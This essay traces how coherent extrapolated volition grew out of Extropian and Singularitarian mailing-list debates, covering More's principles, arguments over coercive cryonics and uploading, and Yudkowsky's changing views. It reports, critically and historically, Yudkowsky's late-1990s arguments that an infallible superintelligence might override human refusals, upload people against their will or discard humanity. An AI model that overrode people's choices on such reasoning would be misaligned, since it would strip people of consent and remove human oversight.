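# Origins of coherent extrapolated volition in the Extropian and Singularitarian communities

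## What the 2004 proposal says, and who the Extropians and Singularitarians were

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal programmers should give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, described it in an essay dated May 2004. He argued that such a machine should act on what humanity would decide if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together.

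Yudkowsky developed coherent extrapolated volition among the Extropians and the Singularitarians, two overlapping groups who communicated mostly by email. Their members hoped to live much longer, think much better and eventually become more than human. These hopes were unusual, which raises the question of how much the movement's wish to improve human beings shaped a plan meant to represent everyone.

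### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004) introduces "volition", the central term of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, with a guessing game. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A follows his instructions but does not help him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

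Yudkowsky tries four ways of stating what went wrong when Fred chose box A and the diamond was in box B. Fred would have been happier opening box B. He would regret choosing A but not choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All four agree in this case, but they can differ in others, since people can be content with a choice they would never have made had they known the facts. The last version, about what Fred would choose if he knew better, is the closest to the general proposal. Yudkowsky calls the step from the decision to the volition "extrapolation". The AI models how a person's judgment would change under some stated improvement, and takes the choice that the improved person would make.

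Yudkowsky then gives Fred a harder question. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him how to write the code of a Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to remain beneficial to people as it improves itself). Fred has some relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. To answer the rest of the question, he would need years of education and answers to moral questions he cannot yet frame, and Yudkowsky adds that he might also have to become smarter. This last requirement raises the question of the movement's influence. We can see that Fred wants box B without a theory of human enhancement, but a Fred who has become more intelligent in order to answer looks rather like what the Extropians hoped people would become.

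Yudkowsky asks what humanity as a whole would want if people were improved in four ways. They would have the facts that Fred lacks (*knew more*), and they would think better as well as faster (*thought faster*). Desires they disown would carry less weight (*were more the people we wished we were*). They would also have developed in each other's company rather than each alone in a padded cell (*had grown up farther together*). The word "coherent" adds the condition that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky meant this as the "initial dynamic", the first decision procedure that the programmers install, which extrapolated humanity could later rewrite or replace.

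In June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* that the AI treat its own decision process as an approximation to humanity's. The AI would approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide. He considered this more general than what humankind would want, because people make some decisions that no neat list of wants can describe. He rejected a design in which the AI looks up humanity's volition and tries to satisfy it, because such an AI could succeed by altering people until their wants were easy to satisfy.

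Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the problem was designing a framework for the AI's fixed goal that would not lead automatically to human extinction. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought keeping a well-specified goal intact while the AI rewrote itself was fairly straightforward in theory. He placed the essay's subject, choosing something nice for the AI to do, about midway between the two in difficulty. He compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution, but wrote the essay because he felt obliged to disclose his plans.

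### Max More and the Extropians

The Extropian movement began with a magazine, *Extropy*, whose title is a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student who had promoted cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) in England, moved to the University of Southern California in the late 1980s and started the magazine there with a fellow student, Tom Morrow. The first issue appeared in 1988. O'Connor took the name Max More to remind himself of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) and *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) date the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992. *The Subculture*, an account of the early community, dates it to 1990, as the membership grew from a few dozen to a couple of hundred.

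Bostrom and Hughes were participants as well as historians. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association as a politically broader organization for the same interests, and the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary. Hughes in particular was arguing against the Extropians' politics, so his less flattering remarks about them are best read with that in mind.

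The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself while remaining human. More gave the word its modern sense. In a 1990 essay that Hughes quotes, he applied it to philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". Transhumanism in this sense is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. A posthuman is a descendant of humans whose abilities far exceed those of anyone now alive. Extropianism was More's own version of transhumanism. Its principles included boundless expansion and self-transformation, and in its early years its politics were firmly libertarian.

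Transhumanists constantly discussed uploading, which means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Bostrom describes it in three steps: scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run the whole structure on a powerful machine. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive this. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, the economist Hanson (1994) worked out how uploading would affect the labour market. He reasoned that uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so wages would fall even as total wealth rose.

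The Extropians' most important institution was probably their mailing list, which opened in 1991. Hughes writes that it and its offshoots had thousands of subscribers over the following decade. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page about a searchable online archive of the list, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and 256,000 messages over twenty years when the successor list is included. The page's list of notable members includes Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

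The Extropians were a narrow group. Hughes reports a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of the Extropians who answered were male, more than half were under thirty, and some 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. On average, they expected the next breakthrough to radically reshape humanity's future in 2017, and only about a fifth expected no such event. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are rough, but the slant is too strong to be explained by who replied.

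### Yudkowsky and the Singularitarians

Yudkowsky was on the list by November 1996, when he was seventeen. That month he wrote to someone *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, and the letter survives in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He explained that the Extropians had discussed inviting this person to join them but that nobody had done so, because "actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". He then offered a six-line introduction to the Singularity.

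The word "Singularity" has several meanings. Bostrom traces the relevant one to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. On Yudkowsky's mailing lists, "the Singularity" came to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever followed from it.

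His six lines restated Good's argument as arithmetic. Yudkowsky assumed that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, faster computers do it faster, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before: eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half. The series adds up to three years, at which point the formula gives infinite computing power. He estimated that the human brain had a hundred thousand times the power of the computers of the day. Closing that gap would take about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and adding the last three years gave him a date of roughly 2025. In the same letter he called the arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another, but he still told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years.

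By 1998 he was drawing a line between the Extropians and people like himself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down*, ranked audiences by "shock level", meaning the most drastic ideas they could contemplate calmly:

| Shock level | Ideas a person takes in stride | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| One | virtual reality, *Wired* magazine | technophiles |
| Two | medical immortality, travel between planets | the average science fiction fan |
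| Three | nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading, minor intelligence enhancement | the average Extropian |
| Four | the Singularity, complete revision of the mind, "Powers" | the Singularitarians |

"Powers" is Vinge's word for minds too far above ours to understand. Yudkowsky held that ideas more than one level above a person's own will frighten that person. The scale measured composure, not knowledge. Two years later, however, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, conceded that nearly everyone used it to describe what fascinated them.

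In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened a mailing list for the fourth group. He announced it on 5 April in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) and set the launch for the 11th. The message's charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats the March date, but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday, so the charter's month is almost certainly a slip. Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and invited applicants to name Extropians who could vouch for them. He also repeated his 1996 complaint that too little of the old list's discussion concerned what to do now. He wanted members with time, brains, influence or money, and admitted that he would relax the standards for a millionaire. Members could discuss ethics, or whether a future was desirable in principle, only in passing.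 He referred such questions, which became the subject of his 2004 essay, back to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. The definition excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity only for herself. SL4, short for Shock Level Four, followed within weeks as a more general discussion list. Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, and subscribers discussed the computer scientist Bill Joy's warnings of human extinction that March in a thread preserved by Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*. The list is therefore older than the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. A note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document of the same year,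 confirms the month.

The Singularity Institute and SL4 kept ties to the Extropians. In March 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: What is Extropy? (Draft on web)*, suggested edits to More's definition of extropy. A message in Molloy (2000), *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, shows that Brian Atkins wrote to the Extropians list from a posthuman.com address a few weeks after the Singularity Institute's founding. In 2001 Yudkowsky posted the Singularity Institute's draft on Friendly AI to the Extropians list for comment, "circulating in the community first". The Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first online chat, as Yudkowsky (2002) told subscribers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. These messages show close contact among the leading figures, but not how many ordinary subscribers the lists shared.

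By May 2004 the Institute was still tiny. In *The SIAI Voice*, its new executive director, Emerson (2004), reported two major gifts for March and April, of $7,000 and $1,200, and asked for matching funds towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The bulletin describes the Institute's mission as Friendly AI and "responsible intelligence enhancement". AI had priority because it looked quicker and cheaper than connecting brains to computers, and with more money the Institute would have supported other projects too. The Institute was also sponsoring that summer's transhumanist conference, where the president of the Extropy Institute was to speak. So in the month of the 2004 text, its publisher openly regarded AI as one of several routes to greater intelligence. This is good evidence about the publisher's aims, but only indirect evidence about the essay's contents.

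The essay first circulated on the SL4 wiki as "Collective Volition". In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, a notice for Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity he would "assume the entire human species is okay with this". The Institute announced the text on its own site in August. Yudkowsky is the only author, and the citation on the later reissue names the Singularity Institute in San Francisco as publisher. Someone must have written that citation later, since the Institute did not leave the Atlanta area for California until February 2005.

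### Three grades of evidence

Shared servers and conferences do not prove that an idea passed from the movement into the proposal. There are three kinds of evidence for that, some much stronger than others.

The strongest evidence of influence is a writer naming the source, because readers don't have to infer the connection. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarians had "inherited from the transhumanists" their fascination with technology.

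Continuity, where the same person argued the same thing earlier, is a weaker connection. In his 1996 letter, Yudkowsky saw no reason why people should not think millions of times faster, or add new neurons and rearrange them at will. In the 2004 text, "thought faster" also covers thinking with more neurons. He plainly had the idea long before it entered the proposal, but he may have brought it to the Extropians rather than got it from them. In 1996 he was also recommending changes to real brains, whereas the 2004 proposal changes a model of a person to find out what that person would decide.

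Resemblance between two texts is the weakest grade of evidence that one influenced the other. More renamed himself to express his resolve to become "smarter, fitter, and healthier", and Yudkowsky's 2004 text appeals to the people we wish we were. But the wish to be better is much older than either man. Bostrom traces transhumanism to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, and quotes Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 had God tell man to shape himself into whatever form he preferred. Two writers who draw on the same tradition can sound alike even if neither has read the other. Yudkowsky had certainly read More, so borrowing is possible but unproved.

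## Extropian views on self-improvement and on uploading people against their will

Max More urged people to change themselves with whatever technology would help, but he also held that nobody may force such a change on anyone else. He set out both rules in the Extropian Principles, which he first published in 1990 and kept revising until 2003. A person can follow both by enhancing only her own mind. But the reasons behind the rules conflict when someone refuses a change that would save his life and another person could impose it anyway. Members of the Extropians list argued about that case in 1997, 1998 and 2002. Yudkowsky joined the first argument, seven years before he wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004).

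### The Extropian Principles

Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven principles. The first, Perpetual Progress, commits Extropians to seeking more intelligence, more wisdom and an indefinite lifespan. More described humans as a "transitional stage" between our animal ancestors and our posthuman future, and he thought it absurd to accept natural limits on lifespan meekly. Another principle, Self-Transformation, applies the same ambition to the individual. More recommended computers, meditation, applied psychology and drugs that sharpen the mind. He also expected people to improve their ethics by learning to rise above the hostility and the urge to dominate that evolution had left in them. He thought self-esteem should never become self-satisfaction, because a probing mind can always picture a better self.

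Two other principles protect people who don't want any of this. Under Self-Direction, More wrote, "We decide for ourselves in what ways to change or to stay the same." He rejected coercing people even for their own protection, because he thought compulsion breeds ignorance and weakens the link between what people choose and what happens to them. Under Open Society, he wrote that no group of experts can understand and control a society of people like themselves, and he opposed any centrally planned, coercive attempt to carry out a single vision. Extropians could try to improve others, but only by voluntary means such as setting an example and spreading ideas.

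More, however, had little respect for the choice to stay the same. He praised "transformation over torpor" and called timidity and stagnation unworthy of Extropians. The movement also had unflattering terms for people who declined enhancement and for their views. In a lexicon that More (2001) posted to the list, "deathism" means accepting or glorifying death, "ephemeralists" are people who reject the technology of immortality, and "biological fundamentalism" covers resistance to genetic engineering and to overcoming death. An Extropian could therefore believe that his neighbour had every right to refuse enhancement but was mistaken to do so. This matters for the 2004 proposal because extrapolation is supposed to correct a person's mistakes while keeping their real preferences, and a refusal of enhancement could be either.

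Some members thought that refusing would also be dangerous. *Transforming Ourselves*, a post to the list in November 1996, predicted that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones until humans could no longer control them. It said that restraining the machines might work for a while, but that the only real solution was for people to build powerful machines into their own bodies and minds. If that is right, nobody could safely use the freedom to stay the same. Friendly AI addresses the same worry by changing the machine instead, so that people can remain as they are.

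More's protection for people who stay the same became explicit only in 1998. When More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the list to comment on his draft that September, he explained that the number of principles had grown from five to seven and that he wanted a slightly more sober style. The differences from version 2.6, which More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, had posted for newer subscribers, go beyond style:

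| | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan sought | unlimited | indefinite |
| Principle for society | Spontaneous Order, with the free market as its model | Open Society, with no fixed economic structure |
| Coercion to resist over self-experimentation | the state's | anyone's |
| Place of the passage against coercion | Self-Transformation | Self-Direction |
| Uploading | a possible way of conquering death | not mentioned |
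| Choosing to stay the same | not mentioned | explicitly each person's decision |

More had already rejected paternalistic coercion in the same words in 1996. In that version, the passage follows a complaint about governments that stop people from taking risks with their own bodies, so it mainly defends people who want to experiment. In 1998 he moved it to a principle that applies to everyone, where it also defends people who do not want to experiment. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010), More recalled that Self-Direction complemented Self-Transformation and said that Nietzsche had influenced both.

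The wording grew milder with almost every revision. In the 1992 version (copy hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation), Extropians seek "personal power" and "infinite existence". By 1996 More had replaced power with effectiveness. *Principles of Extropy* (More 2003) describes the lifespan as merely "open-ended" and says humans "can be seen as" a transitional stage. It also explains that "we" means anyone who agrees with what they are reading. This version was current when Yudkowsky wrote the 2004 text, so it is the fairest one to compare with his proposal. Quoting the 1992 version against him would exaggerate what the movement officially believed by then.

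More came to treat the commitments to self-improvement and to an open society as separable. In a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he held that we owe no allegiance to human nature. He supposed that some transhumanists might care so much about becoming more than human that they rejected the principle of an open society, although he thought the principle still suited the great majority.

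The Singularitarians' plan fit awkwardly with another of the seven principles, Practical Optimism, which More contrasted with the faith that an outside force such as God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems. He thought that treating progress as a gift from superior forces made people passive. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had exchanged ideas with Yudkowsky and some other Extropians, described Yudkowsky's plan in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as building a computer smarter than us that could solve the other puzzles for us, including life extension and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could have replied that building such a machine is hardly passive, but once it was running, most of humanity would be receiving the kind of gift that More distrusted.

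### More's optimal persona

More's idea of the "optimal persona" looks like a direct ancestor of Yudkowsky's phrase "the people we wished we were". More dated the term to 1993, and the contents page of Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* from that year lists his essay "Technological self-transformation: Expanding personal extropy". In his 2001 lexicon, he defined the optimal persona as "an imagined model of the ideal person we want to become". He compared this higher, continually developing self to Nietzsche's Übermensch, the superior human being who overcomes himself, but applied the idea to each individual.

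In remarks quoted by Goertzel, More equated the "optimal Extropian" with the Übermensch, but insisted that this figure was no plunderer and would "exude benevolence" out of an excess of health and self-confidence. Goertzel attributes the two remarks to different essays. However, according to More's notes, "Technological self-transformation" appeared in the same issue of *Extropy* as the first remark, so both may well come from the 1993 essay.

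More came even closer to Yudkowsky's phrase in the 1998 *Principles*. He described the human self as a bundle of desires and drives instilled by evolution and culture, and wrote that taking charge of ourselves means choosing among competing desires. Yudkowsky's 2004 text likewise gives less weight to desires that people disown, and both men use the person's own ideal to determine which desires count.

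More and Yudkowsky use the idea of an ideal self differently. More's reader imagines a better self and works to become it, and can revise the picture or give up at any point. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI builds the model of the ideal self, and the person may never see it and need not change. More also had firm opinions about what the ideal should be like, whereas Yudkowsky's phrase leaves that to each person. Someone who wishes she were humbler and more content with an ordinary life would not fit More's picture of the optimal Extropian, but her wish would count in the extrapolation like anyone else's.

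This likeness is evidence of the weakest grade. Yudkowsky could easily have seen the term and borrowed from it, since he had been on the list for five years when More posted the lexicon there. But he could also have reached the idea without More or Nietzsche, as a smoker does when he wishes he didn't want cigarettes.

### "Freedom or death"

The August 1997 argument began with a question about what members had done in their own lives to increase extropy. Brent Allsop replied by recalling his Mormon upbringing, in which people worked very hard to "save" others. His reply survives in den Otter (1997), in *Re [2]: Extropy in the personal sphere*. Den Otter then asked list members how far they would go to save a reluctant loved one, meaning through cryonics.

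In *Re: Freedom or death?*, Allsop (1997) planned to put money aside for friends and relatives once he had signed up for cryonics himself, but he left the choice to them. In the meantime he asked them whether they would accept if somebody else paid, and hoped they would guess who. Another participant claimed that the only reason not to freeze a reluctant person was that you didn't really care. Michael Butler disagreed, and saw no conflict between caring deeply about people and respecting their ownership of themselves. He also endorsed the argument that self-ownership matters because some people understand things about the world that others cannot yet grasp.

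Allsop then raised the harder case of a child of about seventeen. Hal Finney, who had written about electronic cash for *Extropy*, compared it with finding that your child was suicidal or becoming addicted to a harmful drug. He would coerce a ten-year-old but would probably only try to persuade a thirty-year-old, and he called seventeen "a gray area". Finney was using age as a rough measure of competence. Most parents would agree with him, but his answer does not help with a competent adult who still says no.

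Allsop also remarked that a few people on the planet surely knew what was better for him than he did. Fred was in the same position when he chose between the two boxes. Eric Watt Forste replied that even if such people exist, only Allsop could know which of them he trusted. An adult who follows an expert has chosen the expert, so the final judgement is still his own. Forste's reply is a good argument against an uninvited rescuer. It also applies to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which makes a better-informed version of Fred the authority on what Fred wants, even though the present Fred has not chosen that authority.

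On 11 August den Otter asked whether kidnapping or murder was the worse crime, and added that the question was rhetorical. By then some members had lost patience. Butler (1997) opened *PLONK and some other words* with "plonk", the customary announcement that a reader will ignore someone's messages from now on. He then asked in return whether life or liberty is the more important right, to whom, and when. Yudkowsky answered den Otter less than two hours later.

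### Yudkowsky's exception for Powers

Yudkowsky began by denying that the question was rhetorical. He quoted an essay from his website in which he had written that he had learned to value free will over human life, because death is too common and too simple to count as evil. About 150,000 people die every day, and their minds simply stop. He thought a mind was complicated enough for someone to pervert it in truly evil ways, and he reserved the word "evil" for that. He admitted that he could not fully put these intuitions into words, and that some of his terms were less than a week old.

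Yudkowsky then applied this to cryonics and uploading. He found cryonics easy to judge because doctors freeze people only after death, so freezing overrides nobody's will, and a person who wakes up unhappy about it can still commit suicide. Uploading was harder because the person is alive and refusing. He held that no human may order it, but he expected that the Powers would be doing the uploading by the time it was possible, and he thought they might be entitled to overrule humans.

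Yudkowsky defended this exception by saying that humans developed rules against overriding each other's wishes to protect themselves from human nature. People have always justified coercion by claiming to be right, and they have often been wrong. A Power might make the same claim and actually be right. If Powers never make mistakes, he argued, they might live by different rules.

Yudkowsky supported this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter had proposed that each player assume the other's choice depends on his own, which makes cooperation the sensible choice. Yudkowsky thought this assumption was false for humans, who cooperate by pretending that it is true. Two Powers could make it true by running the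 same line of reasoning, which would guarantee that they reached the same decision. A Power facing a human would not need to pretend, because it could work out the human's whole train of thought in advance and defect whatever the human was going to do. He allowed that the Power might cooperate anyway, but humans would have no way to punish it if it didn't.

This reasoning shows only that a Power could ignore our wishes safely, not that it would be right to do so. To show that a Power could be justified, Yudkowsky relied on a different claim, that it "knows" what is right and wrong "in terms of ultimate meaning". For this to be true, there must be a fact about whether this person ought to live on as an upload, whatever the person thinks about it, and the Power must be able to know that fact with no chance of error. Yudkowsky ruled out even the possibility that the Power was hallucinating.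 Without such a fact, the Power and the human merely want different things, and the Power would get its way only because it is stronger.

At that time Yudkowsky believed that moral truth exists and that a good enough mind could discover it, a belief he later gave up. *Re: Uploading*, a message from September 1997, argues more cautiously that until someone finds an objective meaning of life, we have no idea what death is or whether it is bad. On this view, freezing is still a sensible bet, because it leaves a person worse off in very few scenarios. But people can make that bet only for themselves, and it gives nobody a reason to overrule a person who has considered the odds and declined.

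Even if moral truth exists, a Power would not necessarily upload people by force. A mind that knew everything about right and wrong might know that one should respect a refusal. Yudkowsky's account of evil partly supports this. If death only erases a mind, while perverting a mind is truly evil, a Power should worry much more about tampering with people than about letting them die. He did not discuss whether a faithful copy, made against a person's will, would count as tampering. He wrote only that Powers "might" overrule us, and in his summary that he couldn't guarantee they would respect our wishes.

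More's objection to coercion rests on two arguments. The first, that experts cannot understand a whole society, fails if one of the experts is infallible. The second, that people should choose what happens to them, still applies when a Power rescues someone against his will, however wise the Power is. The version of the *Principles* in force in August 1997 contained both arguments, so Yudkowsky was already departing from Extropian doctrine on involuntary uploading, although he followed it strictly where humans were concerned.

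He allowed no exception for humans. He told den Otter that "*you* are not a Power", and that the rest of the list would have to enforce the rules if den Otter broke them. He said people must respect each other's opinions even when those opinions are obviously wrong or fatal. He added that forcing cryonics on people might provoke a worldwide backlash against all technology.

Yudkowsky's strictness on this point may come partly from his family life. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky developed a severe lack of energy after seventh grade, and his parents could not help him until they let him take control of his own life. Yudkowsky said that this had taught him how much damage loving and well-meaning people can do when they don't understand, and he cited it as a source of his libertarian politics. More's *Principles* may therefore have influenced his respect for refusals less than this experience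 did, which would limit how much of that respect can be credited to the movement.

The exchange is good evidence that Yudkowsky was already working in 1997 on a problem he addressed again in 2004, which is when a mind far above ours may act against what a person says. His answer changed completely. In 1997 he thought a Power could overrule a refusal because it knew what was right, while in the 2004 text an AI may depart from Fred's request because Fred would have asked for something else if he had known more. When Yudkowsky returned to uploading and consent in that text, he no longer held the premise that had supported his exception.

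Lee Daniel Crocker followed up the next day with *I intend, therefore I am* (Crocker, 1997), which reported that speakers at that year's Extropian conference had kept returning to the idea that identity consists of goals, values and intentions. At the conference, More had talked about handing over memory, physical upkeep and even some personality traits to technological agents. What remained as "you" was how you chose to use them. This view of identity makes forced rescue look worse, because if a person is mainly his choices, a rescuer who preserves his memories but overrules his most important choice has saved rather little of him.

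### Rescuing people who are too mad to agree

In February 1998 den Otter argued with another member, Darren Reynolds, about suicide. In *Re: PHIL: Extropy, Boundaries and Suicide* (den Otter, 1998), he claimed that surviving and thriving are the only things that really matter. Later that day Reynolds quoted him as saying that you should try to save someone you care about even if the person doesn't want it "at this time". Den Otter argued that freedom of choice doesn't apply to the mentally ill, just as it doesn't apply to small children. He thought unbearable suffering was the only rational reason to die. If medicine could not yet cure the suffering, he recommended euthanasia followed by freezing, so that later doctors could revive and cure the patient.

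With the words "at this time," den Otter appealed to what the patient would want later, once cured, an argument he had not needed in 1997. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly when he observed that Fred would regret choosing box A. But den Otter had decided in advance what the cured patient would say. If suffering is the only rational reason to die, then anyone who refuses rescue for a religious reason, or because he thinks one lifetime is enough, must be irrational, and others can ignore his refusal. An honest extrapolation has to allow that some people would still refuse after learning everything relevant.

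The question came up again in April 2002, in a thread on how to define friendliness in an AI. Robert Bradbury, whom More had thanked for his comments on drafts of version 3.0, wrote that "nonvolitional uploading would violate Extropian principle #6", which is Self-Direction in that version. He said some people might prefer to develop on their own into Aristoi, the greatly enhanced rulers in a science fiction novel by Walter Jon Williams. He thought this would be impossible for anyone living inside a "Sysop", the lists' word for an AI that would run the physical world as a system operator runs a computer. He compared living inside one to returning to the womb, and said he would think hard before doing so.

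Samantha Atkins (2002), in *Re: Definitions of friendliness?*, quoted Bradbury and disagreed with him. She asked what to do about a madman who will destroy himself and others without treatment but is too mad to agree to it. One could treat him, kill him, restrain him or let nature take its course, which she doubted was best. She then imagined a compassionate superintelligence that finds much of humanity in this condition. These people cannot accept a cure because it would change who they are more than they could bear, and they are about to destroy each other and the saner people too.

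Atkins's comparison is strongest where other people are in danger. Even a strict defender of Self-Direction can stop a madman from killing his neighbours, because the neighbours also have a right to direct their own lives. That doesn't settle the case that had divided the list in 1997, of someone who refuses uploading and endangers only himself. The comparison also needs someone to decide who is mad. Atkins stipulated the madness in her example, but a real superintelligence would have to diagnose it, possibly in people who thought the superintelligence was mistaken. Unlike Yudkowsky in 1997, she did not claim that a superintelligence would know an ultimate moral truth. She wrote about the possibility of fulfilling people's "own deepest desires", which is closer to the language of the 2004 text, though again this is only a resemblance.

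She imagined a gentler rescue than seizing people and uploading them. She would not be surprised if the superintelligence kept scans of everyone, accurate to a fraction of a second, and used them to bring people back in different circumstances if a calamity struck. Like Yudkowsky's defence of cryonics, this delays the intervention until after death. But the machine would have to scan people while they were alive, and someone who had firmly refused to be uploaded could still wake up in a simulation after dying.

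Atkins thought such a person would have lost very little. She argued that if a superintelligence had as much control over space and time as many on the list expected, the difference between a simulation and reality would hardly matter, and she saw no reason why life in a simulation should be less free. Anyone who wanted to become an Aristoi could still do so, given enough time and a bit of a safety net. Her reply addresses the fear that simulated life is fake, but Bradbury objected to living under a machine's management, and that objection would also apply to an AI that never uploaded anyone.

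## From serving the Singularity to respecting human choices, 1996 to 2003

Yudkowsky was defending the Sysop on the Extropians list in March 2000, two years before Bradbury said he would think hard about living inside one. The idea was part of a change in Yudkowsky's view of whose purposes a superintelligence should serve. In the late 1990s he thought it should serve whatever is objectively right, and that it would work out what that was without our help. By 2001 he thought it should mainly serve the wishes of each individual. This change gave considerable protection to people who wanted to stay human, who had no real protection under his earlier view.

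### Powers that would find out what is right

In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", a correspondent named Twirlip asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure of himself. Yudkowsky's statement that "the Powers will be ethical" looked especially like an article of faith, so he explained his reasoning. He began with someone who crosses a room to fetch a tissue. She wants the tissue to blow her nose, and she wants to blow her nose to stop an itch. If she already has a tissue at hand, she has no reason to cross the room. Most goals depend on further goals like this, and the chain usually ends in something that evolution or our upbringing gave us and we have never questioned.

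Yudkowsky expected a Power, meaning a superintelligence, to question everything, including its final goal. It would look for a goal that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life and compared to a First Cause. He thought this goal would be the same for every mind. He couldn't work out what it was, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning" of finding the real one by creating the Singularity. He opposed building anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics into an AI, because fixed rules might stop the AI from acting on the Meaning after finding it.

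This gave humans only conditional protection. Yudkowsky reasoned that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know that and leave us alive. If our lives have no such meaning, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that our lives do have meaning, but said he had not published all his reasons.

By 1997 he had an argument that seemed to make building a superintelligence the right choice whatever the truth about morality. He reconstructed it eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), an essay about his own mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and compare two actions, A and B. The difference between their expected values is

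*p* × (value of A − value of B, if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The last term is zero because nothing is better than anything else if life is meaningless. Only the cases where life has meaning can make one action better than the other, so we should act as if it does, however small *p* may be. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so we need a superintelligence to find it. The younger Yudkowsky answered the objection that the superintelligence would wipe us out by saying that the objector must think either that wiping us out is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine can't be wrong either.

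The arithmetic is correct, though Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that it would work just as well if everything had a value of 100. The argument fails in its reply to the objector, which leaves out the possibility that wiping us out is wrong and the superintelligence does it anyway. Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he thought of "should" as a force that compels any mind that discovers it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever would compel an arbitrary mind is also what people mean by "right". He had also guessed that morality was connected to the mysteries of consciousness and existence, and that all three might involve physics beyond human understanding. That gave him another reason to leave the problem to a superintelligence.

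Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he didn't trust his memory of these ideas, and he refused to reread his old work because it was too painful. But what he wrote at the time supports his account. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that true beliefs survive an increase in intelligence better than false ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some level of intelligence, a mind's rational goals would be certain to displace its arbitrary ones. He scorned people who expected to keep enjoying chocolate after the Singularity. He also considered whether superintelligences might keep goals that humans had programmed into them, but called this "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and warned that nobody should try it. In 2001 he published a book-length plan for an AI that would learn its goals from humans.

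In the same essay, Yudkowsky reduced humanity's fate to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed our atoms and didn't value us, we would die. If they valued us, they would either turn us into superintelligences by force or let us live on in a simulated world "until we grow up". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, and said that they changed from month to month.

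In 1998 he thought that people might be able to stay human, but only if the Powers happened to allow it, and he regarded staying human as a sort of childhood. He recognized that some might not want to be uploaded, even into an identical form, but he called it "not plausible" that superintelligences would remain on Earth and help only those who asked. In 2001 he adopted something very close to that scenario as his working model.

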